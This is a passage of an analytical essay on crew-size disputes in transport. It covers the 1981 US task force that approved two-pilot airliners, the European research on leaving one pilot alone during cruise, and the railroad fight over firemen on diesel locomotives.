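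The task force then built its own database of the 230 accidents that American scheduled passenger jets had between 1971 and 1980, so that it would not rely on data others had filtered. Investigators had named a crew member as a cause or factor in only 74 of them. The table gives the results for all 230, along with the task force's figures for near misses and midair collisions.

| Measure | Years | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
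|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents per million departures | 1971–80 | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Accidents per million flight hours | 1971–80 | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Reported near misses per million departures | 1975–80 | 15.09 | 25.17 |
| Reported near misses per million flight hours | 1975–80 | 16.02 | 15.19 |
| Avoidable midair collisions per million departures | 1967–79 | 0.220 | 0.207 |

Most of the large gap in the first row came from the Boeing 747, where many of the accidents were injuries in turbulence, which a third crew member does not cause. Dividing by flight hours instead of departures also shrinks the gap, because by these rates the average flight lasted about 55 minutes with a two-person crew and an hour and 48 minutes with three. The task force preferred to divide by departures because most accidents happen near airports, but injuries in turbulence at cruising altitude depend more on hours.

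The row on midair collisions covers three accidents with two-person crews and five with three-person crews. It leaves out collisions that the crew could not have avoided, and one involving a DC-9 with an extra captain in the cockpit. One more collision in either group would have changed the order of the two groups or widened the difference between them.

### What crews reported

Accidents were too rare to show whether one crew size was safer, so both sides looked at smaller errors, which happen more often. The FAA had acted on 258 violations of its rules by airline crews from 1975 to 1979, and the task force attributed 189 of them to the crew. Two-person crews committed 67 of these and three-person crews 109, and the crew size was unknown for the other 13. The task force found no significant difference after adjusting for how much each group flew. The flight engineers' union, using violations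 from 1968 to 1978, reported that the two-person DC-9's rate was about twice that of the three-person 727.

ALPA's best evidence came from a voluntary NASA system in which pilots and controllers report hazards, including their own mistakes. ALPA found that two-person crews reported significantly more departures from their assigned altitude. The task force checked this using 282 such reports from 1978 to 1980, 149 of which involved two-engine jets. The forms did not record crew size, so its analysts worked it out from the pilots' descriptions in 86 cases and estimated the rest. Their result agreed with ALPA's. Two-person crews also reported more trouble with distractions.

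The task force set the altitude reports aside because they were voluntary and nobody had verified them, and because neither accidents nor violations showed the same difference. The objection about volunteers is a good one, since two-person crews may have been more willing to report. The objection about accidents and violations is weaker, because accidents were too rare to reveal a moderate difference between the crews. The altitude reports did not prove that a third person prevents accidents, but they gave ALPA a better case than its accident studies did.

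The evidence on whether a third crew member helped spot other aircraft was mixed. When three-person crews reported near misses that they had seen in time to avoid, the third person had seen the other aircraft first in 37 percent of cases. That is a high share for someone with a worse view than the pilots, though nobody knows how often a pilot would have seen the aircraft a moment later. In 1969 United and ALPA had found that the third person on a 737 spotted more traffic than either pilot, but the task force gave this finding little weight because everyone in those cockpits had an interest in the result. It also noticed that ALPA wanted the third person to sit at a side-facing panel, where he could see least.

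The National Transportation Safety Board had studied 17 accidents during approach and landing, 12 of them with three-person crews. In only two of the 12 had the third person warned the pilot that the aircraft was off its path. A warning that works usually prevents the accident, so a study of accidents leaves out most flights where the third person's warning worked. The manufacturers' side could nevertheless use the finding to argue that third crew members rarely help.

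Between 1971 and 1980, airlines had 49 cases of a crew member becoming incapacitated in three-person crews and 10 in two-person crews. Per hour flown, the three-person rate was 1.3 times as high. If each person is equally likely to fall ill, a crew of three should have 1.5 times as many cases as a crew of two, so the difference mostly reflects crew size. More important, no scheduled American flight with either crew size had ever had a fatal accident caused by a known incapacitation.

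### Traffic and equipment

The task force did not accept that the sky was "hostile." Controllers' errors involving airline jets had stayed about level since 1975 while traffic grew, and the computers and radars it examined ran almost twice as long between failures in 1980 as in 1977. It also pointed out that ALPA objected to two-person crews on the DC-9-80, 757, 767 and A310, but not on existing jets or new small airliners, which would fly through the same traffic and would also need a third person if traffic required one.

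Both unions had argued from maintenance reports that newer technology broke down more often. The task force answered with the example of the General Electric CF6 engine, which powered newer wide-body jets. In 1976 the CF6 shut down in flight twice as often as the older JT8, but it was in its third full year of service and the JT8 had been flying for 13 years. When analysts compared the engines at the same age, the CF6 had done better in seven of its first eight years.

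### Testing the workload

Douglas relied mainly on a timeline of the crew's tasks, on which the workload in any period is

time the tasks need ÷ time available.

ALPA objected that Douglas had averaged the results. Suppose a ten-minute approach contains five minutes of tasks, for an average workload of 50 percent. If 66 seconds of those tasks fall in the same minute, the crew needs 110 percent of the time it has and must delay or drop something. A third person would be useful in that minute, but the average does not show it. The method also counted only physical actions, as Douglas admitted, and a pilot checking whether a computer is doing the right thing may be working hard without touching anything.

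The union also objected that test pilots and FAA pilots, rather than airline crews, had flown the flight tests. These pilots had made numerous errors even though their workload never became high, and the union wondered how many they would make under real pressure. It wanted full-mission simulation, in which two-person and three-person crews would fly the same difficult flights in a simulator while observers compared their performance.

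This was the most direct test anyone proposed, but it never took place. The FAA said it had no suitable simulators. Manufacturers said an accurate simulator needs data from completed flight tests, so the requirement would delay every new aircraft. The task force added that crews differ so much in skill, training and personality that a practical experiment could not isolate the effect of one extra person. That may be true, but the same problem would make it equally hard to show that two people are as good as three.

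The FAA's reading of the law also made the test unlikely. The agency held that it could only accept or reject the crew a manufacturer proposed, and could not make the manufacturer try a different one. ALPA read the law as allowing any test the administrator thought necessary for safety. Under the FAA's reading, Douglas had to show only that two pilots were enough, even if three would be better, as the union argued.

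ALPA's own workload study was worse than the one the union criticized. It counted the duties in aircraft manuals and found more per crew member in the DC-9-80 than in three-person jets. But many of those duties came before takeoff or after landing, when nobody was in a hurry, and a count doesn't measure how hard each duty is.

The task force decided that Douglas had used the best methods available and that the informed opinion of pilots might be the best measure. But pilots tend to trust the crew size they know, so the answer could depend on which pilots the FAA asked.

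### The findings

The task force reported on July 2, 1981. It found that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely, that the FAA had certified it properly, and that a third crew member "would not be justified in the interest of safety." It was more cautious about the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310 because none of them had finished testing, and it found only that, as designed, they "potentially" could fly safely with two pilots.

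It also adopted several of ALPA's criticisms as recommendations. It advised the FAA to put airline pilots on its certification teams, use better methods for collecting pilots' ratings, test the combinations of broken equipment with which airlines were allowed to fly, and hire people who understood digital systems and software. It advised manufacturers to make more use of realistic simulator flights. It also told the FAA to write the missing chapter on minimum crews in its flight-test guide. Without that chapter, FAA evaluators had relied on past practice and the list of workload factors in the 1965 rule.

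The task force had more confidence in equipment than in another observer to prevent collisions. It supported electronic warning systems, and the FAA had chosen TCAS as its main system nine days before the report.

McLucas and his colleagues rejected the idea that the pilots cared only about jobs or the airlines only about profit. They reasoned that needless crew costs could ruin the airlines that employed the pilots, and that accidents would drive away passengers and could kill airline executives and their families, who also flew. This explains why neither side would want a disaster, but it does not show that neither would stretch the evidence. An unnecessary third pilot would cost an airline money without necessarily ruining it, and the pilots who kept those jobs would benefit directly.

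Homer Mouden of the Flight Safety Foundation told Komons he believed ALPA really thought safety was at stake but was also influenced by concern over jobs. Ten years after the planned stoppage, O'Donnell told Hopkins, "Let's be honest, it was about self-interest." The stoppage had also covered grievances unrelated to crew size.

### From three seats to two

The union's leaders kept their promise. The members surprised Komons more, especially the pilots at United, who had led the opposition. The United pilots asked ALPA's executive board to waive the three-pilot policy, and on August 13, six weeks after the report, they ratified a 26-month contract that let United fly the 737 with two pilots. The contract also accepted whatever crew the FAA approved for the 767. About 6,000 of ALPA's members worked at United, more than at any other airline, so pilots elsewhere could hardly keep resisting.

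Ten days before that vote, more than 11,000 air traffic controllers had gone on strike, and the government was replacing them. Airlines were flying fewer flights, but the air traffic control system was under greater strain than at any other time during the dispute over crew size. The pilots gave up their demand for a third crew member under these conditions, which suggests that fear of traffic had not been their main reason for it.

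Boeing had planned for either outcome. When the task force reported, the company intended to certify the 767 for a crew of three in July 1982 and for a crew of two in February 1983, and it was equipping the first aircraft for three. It then had to convert aircraft already under construction by removing the engineer's station and giving the pilots the controls and displays they needed. Hamilton (2026) ranked the change among the costliest that a manufacturer has made in the middle of production. Airlines wanted it because it saved wages and let pilots qualify on the 757 and 767 together, which made scheduling easier and training cheaper. Komons quoted a cost of $200,000 a year for a third pilot, so an airline would save $4 million on a jet in service for 20 years, before any rise in pay.

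The smaller 757 also nearly had a third cockpit seat. Eastern Air Lines, its first customer, had agreed to one under pressure from unions, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. Union policy required a full engineer's panel on any new jet, however many engines it had.

European pilots had also resisted two-pilot crews. Europilote, an organization of European pilots' unions, held a conference on the three-person cockpit in Frankfurt in December 1979 and published a pamphlet with ALPA the following summer. In it, the unions argued for a third crew member because of workload and urged care with accident statistics, even though the figures they gave favored three. Lufthansa disagreed with the unions and testified in Washington, as did Swissair. The French authorities planned to certify the A310 for two pilots in March 1983, under rules almost identical to the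 American ones, but part of their testing would be closer to what ALPA had wanted. For the last three months, Airbus would have a training simulator in which crews would face emergencies too dangerous to try in the air while an observer recorded their mistakes.

The ruling left flight engineers in place on jets that already had an engineer's panel. The 727, the DC-10, the Lockheed L-1011 and the early 747s still needed a third person to work the panel, so engineers kept flying as long as airlines kept those aircraft. New types had no engineer's seat. Even the redesigned 747 that Boeing brought into service in 1989, the largest airliner of its time, had a cockpit for two. The effect was a little like attrition protection, which lets workers keep their jobs until they leave, except that these jobs ended when the aircraft were retired and the engineers had no promise of keeping them.

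### How much the evidence decided

Hopkins thought the outcome was "a foregone conclusion" and called the union's gains "window dressing". The union had won a voice in certification, better contact with the FAA, and an end to the FAA's attempt to punish pilots with their own cockpit recordings. His view has some merit. The Super 80 was already in production, the chairman had run the agency whose decision he was reviewing, and O'Donnell had accepted the answer before anyone had gathered the evidence. The inquiry also gave O'Donnell a way out of a stoppage he expected to fail.

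The panel's findings suggest that it was not only trying to please the manufacturers. It rejected the main conclusion of Boeing's study, corrected the FAA's figures in a way that was less favorable to two-person crews, and confirmed ALPA's finding about altitude errors. The weakest step in its reasoning was from "no detectable difference" to "at least as safe." It took that step partly because the law required it to decide whether two pilots were enough, which ALPA had never denied.

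The safety record of two-person jets made this answer much easier to defend, because by 1981 it was long enough that any large danger would have shown up. Bargaining and arbitration, as well as evidence, had put two-person crews on the DC-9 and, at most airlines, on the 737. Without that record, the task force would have had to rely on workload tests whose flaws it acknowledged.

ALPA now defends the two-pilot crew that it opposed in 1981. ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* calls two well-trained, well-rested pilots on the flight deck the most important safety feature of an airliner, and accuses those who would cut the crew further of doing it to save money. The union made much the same argument for the third pilot, but its opponents then could point to 14 years of jetliners flying safely with two pilots, and today's opponents have no such record for a smaller crew.

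## The proposal to leave one pilot at the controls

Long flights carry more than two pilots so that they can take turns resting while two stay at the controls. Extended minimum crew operations (eMCO) would cut the crew to two, and during cruise one would sleep while the other flew alone. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would be alone in the cockpit from takeoff to landing.

Aircraft manufacturers took both ideas to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which writes and enforces Europe's air safety rules. The manufacturers working with the agency were Airbus and Dassault, according to ALPA's *A Gamble with Safety* (2024). EASA then paid for a study led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, and the German Aerospace Center ran the simulator flights. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) brings together the study's results.

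A solo stretch could begin only with the autopilot on, no serious faults, and no bad weather or closed airspace expected ahead. The pilots would first brief each other on the state of the aircraft and the nearest usable airports. One would then leave for up to 150 minutes, including time to wake up properly and hear what had happened. If something went wrong, the lone pilot would call the other back early.

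European airlines can already let one pilot nap while the other flies. This "controlled rest" lasts at most 45 minutes, and the pilot who napped must then wait another 20 minutes before taking control. The solo stretches under eMCO would be about three times as long as the nap, and on some aircraft the sleeping pilot would be outside the cockpit.

### What it would save

Duty-time rules limit how long two pilots may fly before the airline has to add a third. If sleep during cruise counted as rest, two pilots could legally fly routes that now need three. If a long-haul pilot cost an airline, for illustration, $250 per flight hour, leaving the third pilot off a 12-hour flight would save $3,000. At 400 such flights a year, the airline would save $1.2 million per aircraft.

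Zon and Roelen went through an airline's costs, from fuel to insurance, and found that eMCO would leave most of them unchanged but add the cost of training, new procedures and new cockpit systems. They gave no savings figure. They expected no economic benefit because they assumed that Europe's duty-time limits would stay as they are. Yet in the same report they defined eMCO as a way to extend flight time with the minimum crew, and gave its aim as fewer pilots on long-haul flights. An airline would therefore have almost no reason to buy the version they costed.

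The unions disagree about whether eMCO would save airlines money. ALPA described the incentive for airlines as "extremely lucrative," while the international federations of pilots, transport workers and air traffic controllers told governments in 2025 that eMCO would raise airlines' costs. ALPA's claim is easier to believe, since manufacturers are unlikely to develop a product that raises their customers' costs.

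### The manufacturers' case

Airbus set out its plans in a December 2022 presentation, "An ambition for long haul flights." Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) listed its design aims in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*. The aircraft would deal with a drowsy or incapacitated pilot, make the cockpit simpler to use, give more help with system failures, recover better from abnormal events and reduce the risk of error. It would also preserve the pilot's role and allow a safe toilet break. Manufacturers told the researchers that modern cockpits already had much of the automation this requires, and that new procedures and training would supply the rest.

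Supporters also say that eMCO would reduce fatigue, and the arithmetic partly supports this. On a flight with nine hours of cruise, three pilots with two always on duty can each rest for three hours. Two pilots with one on duty can each rest for four and a half hours, less the time spent waking up, but each also flies alone for four and a half hours. Zon and Roelen agreed that pilots would have more chances to rest than an ordinary two-person crew has, but could not say whether the pilots would be less tired.

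The companies gave the researchers few details. For example, they said that eMCO aircraft would monitor the pilot, but not how the system would work or what it could detect. Airbus attended only the last of the study's three workshops, in January 2025, according to the attendance lists in Ferraiuolo's *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (2025). By then both simulator experiments were over.

### How the study compared one pilot with two

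The researchers first described how two pilots handle a flight today. They then worked through 25 situations, such as an engine failure, a fuel leak, a sick passenger or a hijacking, and asked what would change if one pilot were asleep. They based their answers on published research, interviews, a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

For the first experiment, Niedermeier and Buch (2025, *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*) put nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. Each crew flew two long-haul flights on which something went wrong while the more senior pilot rested and the other flew alone. On one, a passenger fell ill, seemed to recover and then became critical, while the weather closed Lisbon, the most likely place to land. On the other, the two hydraulic systems failed one after the other.

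All the lone pilots followed the hydraulic checklists correctly, and most found the workload of the medical flight manageable. Their decisions about where to land were weaker. In eight of the 18 flights, the lone pilot started a diversion without waiting for the captain, and in four of those eight the choice of airport changed once the captain was back on duty. One pilot picked Lisbon without noticing that it had closed, and found the mistake only while explaining the plan to the captain. Another flew on toward Iceland, away from airports in the British Isles, because he wanted the captain to share the decision, even though the aircraft's systems indicated that he should land as soon as possible.

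In the hydraulic failure, three of the nine lone pilots rated their mental workload between 8 and 10 out of 10. One accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first failure and noticed only because this set off another warning. Several crews said the A350 had made the task easy and the same failure would have been much harder on an older Airbus.

The procedure also required the returning pilot to touch nothing and take no part in decisions for 15 minutes, to allow for grogginess. The pilot broke this rule in 11 of the 18 simulator flights, even though the crews knew researchers were filming them. Captains are responsible for the aircraft, and many could not sit and watch a junior colleague handle an emergency. Crews are unlikely to follow the rule reliably in a real emergency.

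This experiment could not test grogginess, because the resting pilots waited in a briefing room or the building's coffee bar and did not sleep. It also had no comparison group of two-pilot crews flying the same emergencies from start to finish, so nobody knows how many of the mistakes a normal crew would have made too.

### What sleep did to the crew

The second experiment did include sleep. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia” and Task 6*, wanted ten crews, each flying both with and without an interruption, but had five after ten months of recruiting. They suspected that the early hours, the lack of payment and the politics of eMCO had discouraged pilots from taking part.

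The pilots arrived at three in the morning after about three and a half hours of sleep, and began flying an A320 simulator at six. In two crews, the resting pilot could sleep uninterrupted for up to 130 minutes, and these two pilots slept for 99 minutes on average. In the other three crews, the lone pilot had to wake his colleague after 67 minutes because the destination airport had closed, and three minutes later an engine caught fire.

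The crews with a newly woken pilot fought the fire about as quickly as those whose resting pilot had been awake for an hour, releasing the second extinguisher after an average of 2.0 minutes, compared with 1.8. But one of the three woken pilots judged himself unfit to act, so his crewmate had to do both jobs. The test was also fairly gentle, because all the pilots whose sleep the researchers could record woke from light sleep, and waking from deep sleep or in the middle of the night is worse. Grogginess also usually harms accuracy more than speed, so speed was not the best thing to measure.

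The lone pilots' fatigue may have been the bigger worry. Four of the five reported high levels of fatigue, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The short night was surely part of the cause, and the rules of the experiment also did not allow them coffee or food. The experiment had no comparison crew flying the same schedule with both pilots awake, so Fischer and colleagues could not tell how much of the fatigue came from being alone.

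### The hazards that remained

The most serious problem was that a pilot might become unable to fly while alone. In a 1971 simulator study, a colleague took 90 seconds on average to notice a subtle incapacitation. Zon and Roelen took that as the standard for equipment replacing the colleague, and found none that could meet it. Cameras can track drooping eyelids, but they may not work reliably when a pilot wears sunglasses. Pilots would be unlikely to accept sensors on their heads or chests. Software could look for illogical control inputs, but during cruise a healthy pilot may go a long time without making any inputs at all.

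One manufacturer suggested regular checks by the cabin crew. If a flight attendant looked in every 15 minutes, a pilot who collapsed would go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average, five times as long as with a colleague in the next seat. The attendant might also miss confusion that another pilot would recognize, and cargo flights have no attendants.

Sudden collapse is rare, but milder impairment is more common. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck reported that the 4,161 pilots who answered the study's survey questions on incapacitation described about two cases of a subtly impaired colleague per 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, subtle impairment would occur in about one of every 200 solo stretches of two and a half hours. The figure is rough because the survey did not define the term and the answers probably include many pilots who were just very tired. A long period alone could make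 such tiredness worse.

Sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. Most emergencies at cruising altitude leave a pilot some time to recover from it, but a sudden loss of cabin pressure does not. A person then has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness at 35,000 feet, and the sleeping pilot would have only that long to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask.

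The lone pilot would also have nobody to catch mistakes. Software can check predictable steps, such as whether a pilot is shutting down the correct engine, but the errors in Munich were mostly in choosing an airport, and the researchers found no system that could check every such decision. A smaller concern was that a resting pilot might not be able to get back into the cockpit if a passenger became violent or tried to take over the aircraft.

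The lone pilot would also have to stay strapped in for the whole stretch, although healthy people go to the toilet about every two hours. A pilot who could not wait would leave the controls to someone who had just woken up. The crews in the sleep study thought this might be harder to deal with than fatigue.

### The 2025 conclusion

In June 2025 Zon and Roelen concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated." They said that before eMCO could begin, an aircraft would need to detect full and partial incapacitation as well as a colleague does, and to keep itself in stable flight until the other pilot took over. Its autopilot would have to keep working through system failures. The aircraft would also need to guide a lone pilot through emergency procedures and brief a pilot who had just woken. Some of these capabilities already exist. The A350's autopilot kept working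 through the double hydraulic failure, and some small aircraft can land themselves if the pilot collapses.

The conclusion means that evidence was missing, partly because manufacturers had not supplied it. The researchers repeatedly wrote that they could not judge a system because its maker had given no details. Their report does not bind EASA, which commissioned it to help decide whether to change the rules.

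Full single-pilot operation is further away. European rules already let one pilot carry paying passengers in a propeller aircraft with no more than nine passenger seats, and Europe has certified some small business jets to fly with one pilot. On an airliner, there would be no second pilot resting nearby to take over, and if the pilot became incapacitated during takeoff or landing, there would be almost no time to react. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck concluded that the aircraft would have to be able to fly and land by itself. The pilot's job would then be to make decisions in situations the designers had not foreseen, after hours with little to do.

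One alternative is a pilot on the ground who helps when needed. If each aircraft had its own ground pilot for the whole flight, the airline would save nothing, so each ground pilot would have to supervise several aircraft. That pilot would also have long quiet periods and then sudden emergencies, and would depend on a secure radio link.

EASA once planned to assess whether eMCO could fit into its rules by 2025 and single-pilot flight by 2030. After pilots' unions objected, the agency said it expected no airline to receive approval for eMCO before 2027, ALPA reported. EASA also limited publicity for the study, although it published the reports. In September 2023 it asked the researchers to stop promoting their website, and it decided they should not present at public events because the subject had become so sensitive. The final event became a restricted meeting, and Ferraiuolo recorded that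 28 people attended, against a target of at least 50 outside participants.

### The pilots' campaign

In August 2025 the three international federations, IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA, took their case to the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets global aviation standards. In their paper, *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, they argued that a second pilot shares the work, notices errors and declining judgment, and can take over at once. They added that new pilots learn by flying beside experienced ones, and that many will soon need to because a large generation is retiring. The pilots in the sleep study had raised this concern independently.

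The federations quoted the European conclusion accurately, but went further in three places:

- They called the risks of eMCO "beyond tolerable levels." The study found that nobody had shown the risks to be equivalent, and it did not measure how large they were.
- They wrote that the research indicated an increase in fatigue for the pilot left alone. The pilots did report more fatigue during the solo stretch, but the researchers could not tell whether being alone had caused it. The same paper says that no data exist to properly understand the effects on a pilot working alone.
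- They wrote that the research foresaw no solution to the toilet problem for decades, citing an earlier report from the project. The final report calls it a practical obstacle and gives no time estimate.

ALPA's own statistics have a different weakness. ALPA's *A Gamble with Safety* said that pilots deal with malfunctions on 20 percent of normal flights, and that 99.9994 percent of malfunctions in which they intervene do not end in an accident. These figures show that pilots are valuable, but they cannot show what the second pilot added, because almost all of these flights had two. ALPA had better evidence of the second pilot's value in a 2017 study by the FAA and NASA, which found that pilots dropped tasks and made errors when their workload passed certain limits.

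ALPA also used FAA figures for 1980 to 1989. On charter and other on-demand flights, 32 pilot incapacitations led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. On scheduled airlines, the other pilot recovered the aircraft in all 51 cases. This is strong evidence against a lone pilot in an aircraft that cannot land itself, but weaker evidence against eMCO, where a second pilot would be on board.

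### The American rule

To reduce the crew in the United States, a manufacturer would have to convince the FAA that the smaller crew could handle the workload, as McDonnell Douglas did for the DC-9-80. Even then, an airline could not fly with one pilot, because a separate operating rule, section 121.385 of the federal aviation regulations, requires at least two. One person can't satisfy the rule by performing two jobs at the same time. The rule applies at every stage of a flight, however light the workload. Europe has a similar rule for all jet airliners.

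Section 744 of the FAA bill that Congress considered in 2018 would have set up a research program to support cargo aircraft flown by one pilot with help from computers and a remote pilot. Cargo pilots' unions asked Congress to reject it, citing hacking and accidents involving drones and autonomous vehicles. The section would not have changed the two-pilot rule, but the unions were trying to stop the collection of evidence that might later be used to change it.

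ALPA's *Maintain Pilot Staffing Levels* asks the administration to keep section 121.385 and to redirect research toward other safety work. It also asks Congress to restate that every airliner needs at least two trained pilots. A law would be harder to undo than a regulation, which the FAA can amend. In Canada, a transport ministry official said in 2023 that the government was not considering any change to the two-pilot standard.

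Piedmont and Frontier could pay their pilots to give up the third seat on the 737 because only contracts required it. An airline can't buy out the two-pilot minimum in section 121.385 this way, because it is set by regulation. A union might still bargain for a contract clause requiring two pilots, which would protect its members if the regulation changed, but the airline could later offer to pay them to give it up.

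### Who has to prove what

In 1981 the presidential task force considered whether two pilots were enough. The Air Line Pilots Association had to show that a third would make flying safer, but could not. The standard for extended minimum-crew operations is an equivalent level of safety, so those who want fewer pilots at the controls have to show that safety would not decline. Under this standard the pilots, who lost in 1981, are winning.

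The choice of rule might have changed either result. The 1981 task force could set aside the evidence that two-person crews reported more altitude errors, but under today's standard the manufacturers would have had to explain it. The lone pilots in Munich completed their checklists and kept control of the aircraft, which might have largely satisfied a panel that asked only whether one pilot can cope with cruise on a modern jet.

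The stricter rule is reasonable. By 1981, two-person jets had a long enough safety record to rule out a very large danger. No airline has flown large jets with one pilot alone at the controls for hours at a time, so regulators have no such record and should ask for more evidence.

But the requirement is almost impossible to meet if taken literally. Detecting a 25 percent difference in accident rates would take 1.1 billion flights with each crew size. The world's airlines made 31 million flights in 2022, and at that pace 1.1 billion flights would take about 35 years of the entire world's traffic. Simulators help only if researchers use far more crews. If nine crews face an emergency and none fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 28 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 crews without a failure.

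Equivalence is also much stricter than a comparison of costs and benefits. If each accident costs $1.5 billion, as in the earlier illustration, the $3,000 saved per flight would outweigh the added danger unless eMCO caused more than two extra accidents per million flights. That is ten times the rate of 0.2 per million used for a safe modern aircraft. If a large jet's crash cost three times as much, the break-even point would still be more than three times that rate. Few passengers would accept this trade, and they would bear most of the risk while the airline kept the money. Equivalence protects them, but it also rules out even a small increase in risk, however large the saving.

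A workable test would therefore measure functions instead of accidents. For example, a manufacturer can build a system that notices an incapacitated pilot and measure whether it meets the 90-second standard. Regulators could set similar targets for cross-checking and for waking the second pilot. The unions would probably not accept this. In their ICAO paper, IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA doubted that the new threats could "ever be effectively addressed," a position that gives manufacturers no standard to meet.

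The unions' best argument is that eMCO should be compared with two pilots using the same new technology. In a passage that ALPA quoted, the European Cockpit Association, which represents European pilots' unions, asked why manufacturers don't put the technology into two-pilot cockpits if it is ready. One pilot with better equipment might be as safe as two pilots are today but less safe than two pilots with that equipment. ALPA lost with a similar argument in 1981, and the equivalence standard doesn't settle the matter in the unions' favor, since it compares eMCO with the crews and aircraft flying now.

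If the equipment went into two-pilot cockpits first, airlines could also count how often it missed a drowsy pilot or raised a false alarm while a colleague was still there to notice. That would give the manufacturers the record they lack at little risk to passengers, but the systems would have to be paid for years before an airline could save a pilot's wages.

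## Firemen on diesel locomotives

A union contract was the main reason American diesel locomotives carried a fireman, whereas a federal regulation requires two pilots on an American airliner. Some states also required a fireman under "full-crew" laws. The railroads first asked to drop the position in 1956 but did not reach a lasting settlement until 1972.

On a steam locomotive, the fireman kept the fire burning while the engineer drove. On hand-fired engines this was hard labor. In 1930 Canadian firemen complained about a model that could take 28 tons of coal in twelve hours, according to the Kellock Commission (1957), a Canadian royal commission that studied the job. When the fire allowed, the fireman also watched the track from the left side of the cab, passed signals to the engineer, reminded him of train orders and looked back along the train for trouble.

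A diesel locomotive generates electricity to drive its axles, and nobody has to tend a fire. The union's lawyer told the Kellock Commission that the fireman's main function had disappeared. The union and the railway disagreed about whether the fireman's smaller duties still required a separate crew member.

### How the fireman stayed aboard

The first diesels on American main lines, in the early 1930s, ran with an engineer alone. In 1935 the Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen threatened to strike the Chicago, Burlington & Quincy, and the railroad agreed to carry a fireman on its diesel passenger trains. Other railroads followed. In February 1937 the union won a national agreement that required a fireman on main-line passenger diesels and on any other diesel with more than 90,000 pounds on its powered axles (Horowitz, *The Diesel Firemen Issue on the Railroads*, 1960).

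The railroads had few diesels, so the concession looked cheap. They estimated its cost at $445,000 a year, while the union expected it to add 700 jobs. These estimates are inconsistent, since $445,000 would have paid 700 firemen only $636 each. The railroads renewed the terms in later contracts, including the National Diesel Agreement of 1950, and by 1958 they were paying freight and yard firemen about $200 million a year. The Presidential Emergency Board of 1963 could not find out what, if anything, the railroads had received in return.

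Like the 80,000-pound threshold for flight engineers, the 90,000-pound limit had little to do with the crew's work. The Kellock Commission found no evidence that it affected safety. Canadian National had two locomotives on Prince Edward Island that had to carry firemen until the railway removed some equipment, which brought their weight below 90,000 pounds.

In 1947 the firemen's union asked for more firemen, with one in the cab at all times and another for every four diesel units or fewer to look after the engine room. The engineers' union wanted the engine-room job, which did not exist at the time, to go to an engineer. The Presidential Emergency Board that heard the firemen's case in 1949 took 5,922 pages of testimony and argument. On safety, the union mainly argued that another fireman was needed because of explosions and fires in the engine. The board found that these were rare and that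 another fireman could do little to prevent most of them, and it called the claim "devoid of merit." The railroads had not asked the board to remove the first fireman.

### Canada settles first

Canadian Pacific proposed in 1956 to stop using firemen on freight and yard diesels. The union struck in January 1957 and went back to work when both sides accepted a royal commission. Its three members heard 119 witnesses and rode in locomotive cabs across Canada and in four European countries. They took the fireman's remaining duties one at a time:

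- **Signals.** The union said that in some places a signal from the ground could reach the engineer only through the fireman. The commissioners visited every place it named, and the union's lawyer conceded that the only real examples were in the Toronto terminals. The company planned to use locomotives there that the engineer could drive from either side.
- **Lookout.** A brakeman already rode on the left side of a freight locomotive, and passenger trains ran with only two people in the cab. The commission thought the union's argument would equally justify "a fourth or a fifth man."
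- **Mechanical help.** Shop crews inspected each locomotive every 6,000 miles, and the company had told train crews to do little more than reset safety devices. The commissioners met only one alarm in all their travels on the railway.
- **Relief.** If an engineer collapsed, the brakeman could stop a freight train, or a dead-man control would stop it automatically when the engineer let go. The company did not plan to put these controls on yard locomotives, because they moved so slowly. The commission recommended them anyway.

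The company had partly created its own evidence on mechanical help by telling firemen to stop patrolling the engine room in October 1956, when it was already trying to abolish the job. The commission's answer on lookout was better, but it did not settle how many accidents a third person in the cab prevented. The commissioners wrote that the union's examples did not bear out its claim "in most of the instances," so a few may have supported it.

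The European trips helped the company most. Dutch engineers worked alone in the cab of every type of locomotive, and Swiss railways required a second person only on certain long runs at night. The union replied that European freight trains were shorter and lighter, but its lawyer admitted that the comparison was a serious obstacle. Nobody argued that the lack of firemen made European railways less safe.

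The commission concluded in December 1957 that Canadian Pacific did not need the firemen, and adopted the company's plan for protecting them. Of the 2,478 freight and yard firemen, the roughly 1,900 hired before April 1953 would keep their jobs until they retired, left or were promoted. Another 477 would become trainmen or yardmen with guaranteed pay. About 100, whom the company had hired after announcing its plans, would get only preference for other jobs. The company expected these protections to cost more than $38 million over ten years, equal to a little over three years of the $11.6 million in annual savings it eventually expected.

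The union rejected the report and struck again in May 1958. Other unions kept the trains running, and the firemen gave in after three days. Canadian National's firemen accepted similar terms in 1959, days before a planned strike. Horowitz concluded that the American union had little chance of winning on the same issue.

### From the 1959 notices to compulsory arbitration

The American railroads had withdrawn their 1956 proposal in exchange for a three-year contract that barred changes to work rules. On November 2, 1959, two days after the bar expired, they served notice that they wanted to decide for themselves when to use firemen on freight and yard diesels, though not on passenger trains. They also challenged other work rules, including those on crew size, and said the whole program would save more than $500 million a year. In September 1960 the unions asked for firemen on more trains and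 for at least a conductor and two brakemen on every crew.

Both sides agreed to put the dispute to a presidential commission, with five members from each side and five from the public. It held 96 days of hearings, and its public members reported in February 1962 that firemen were not essential enough to justify a rule requiring them on all freight and yard diesels. The railroads reluctantly accepted the report, but the unions did not. In March 1963 the Supreme Court held that the two sides had exhausted the usual procedures, so the unions were free to strike and the railroads were free to impose new rules.

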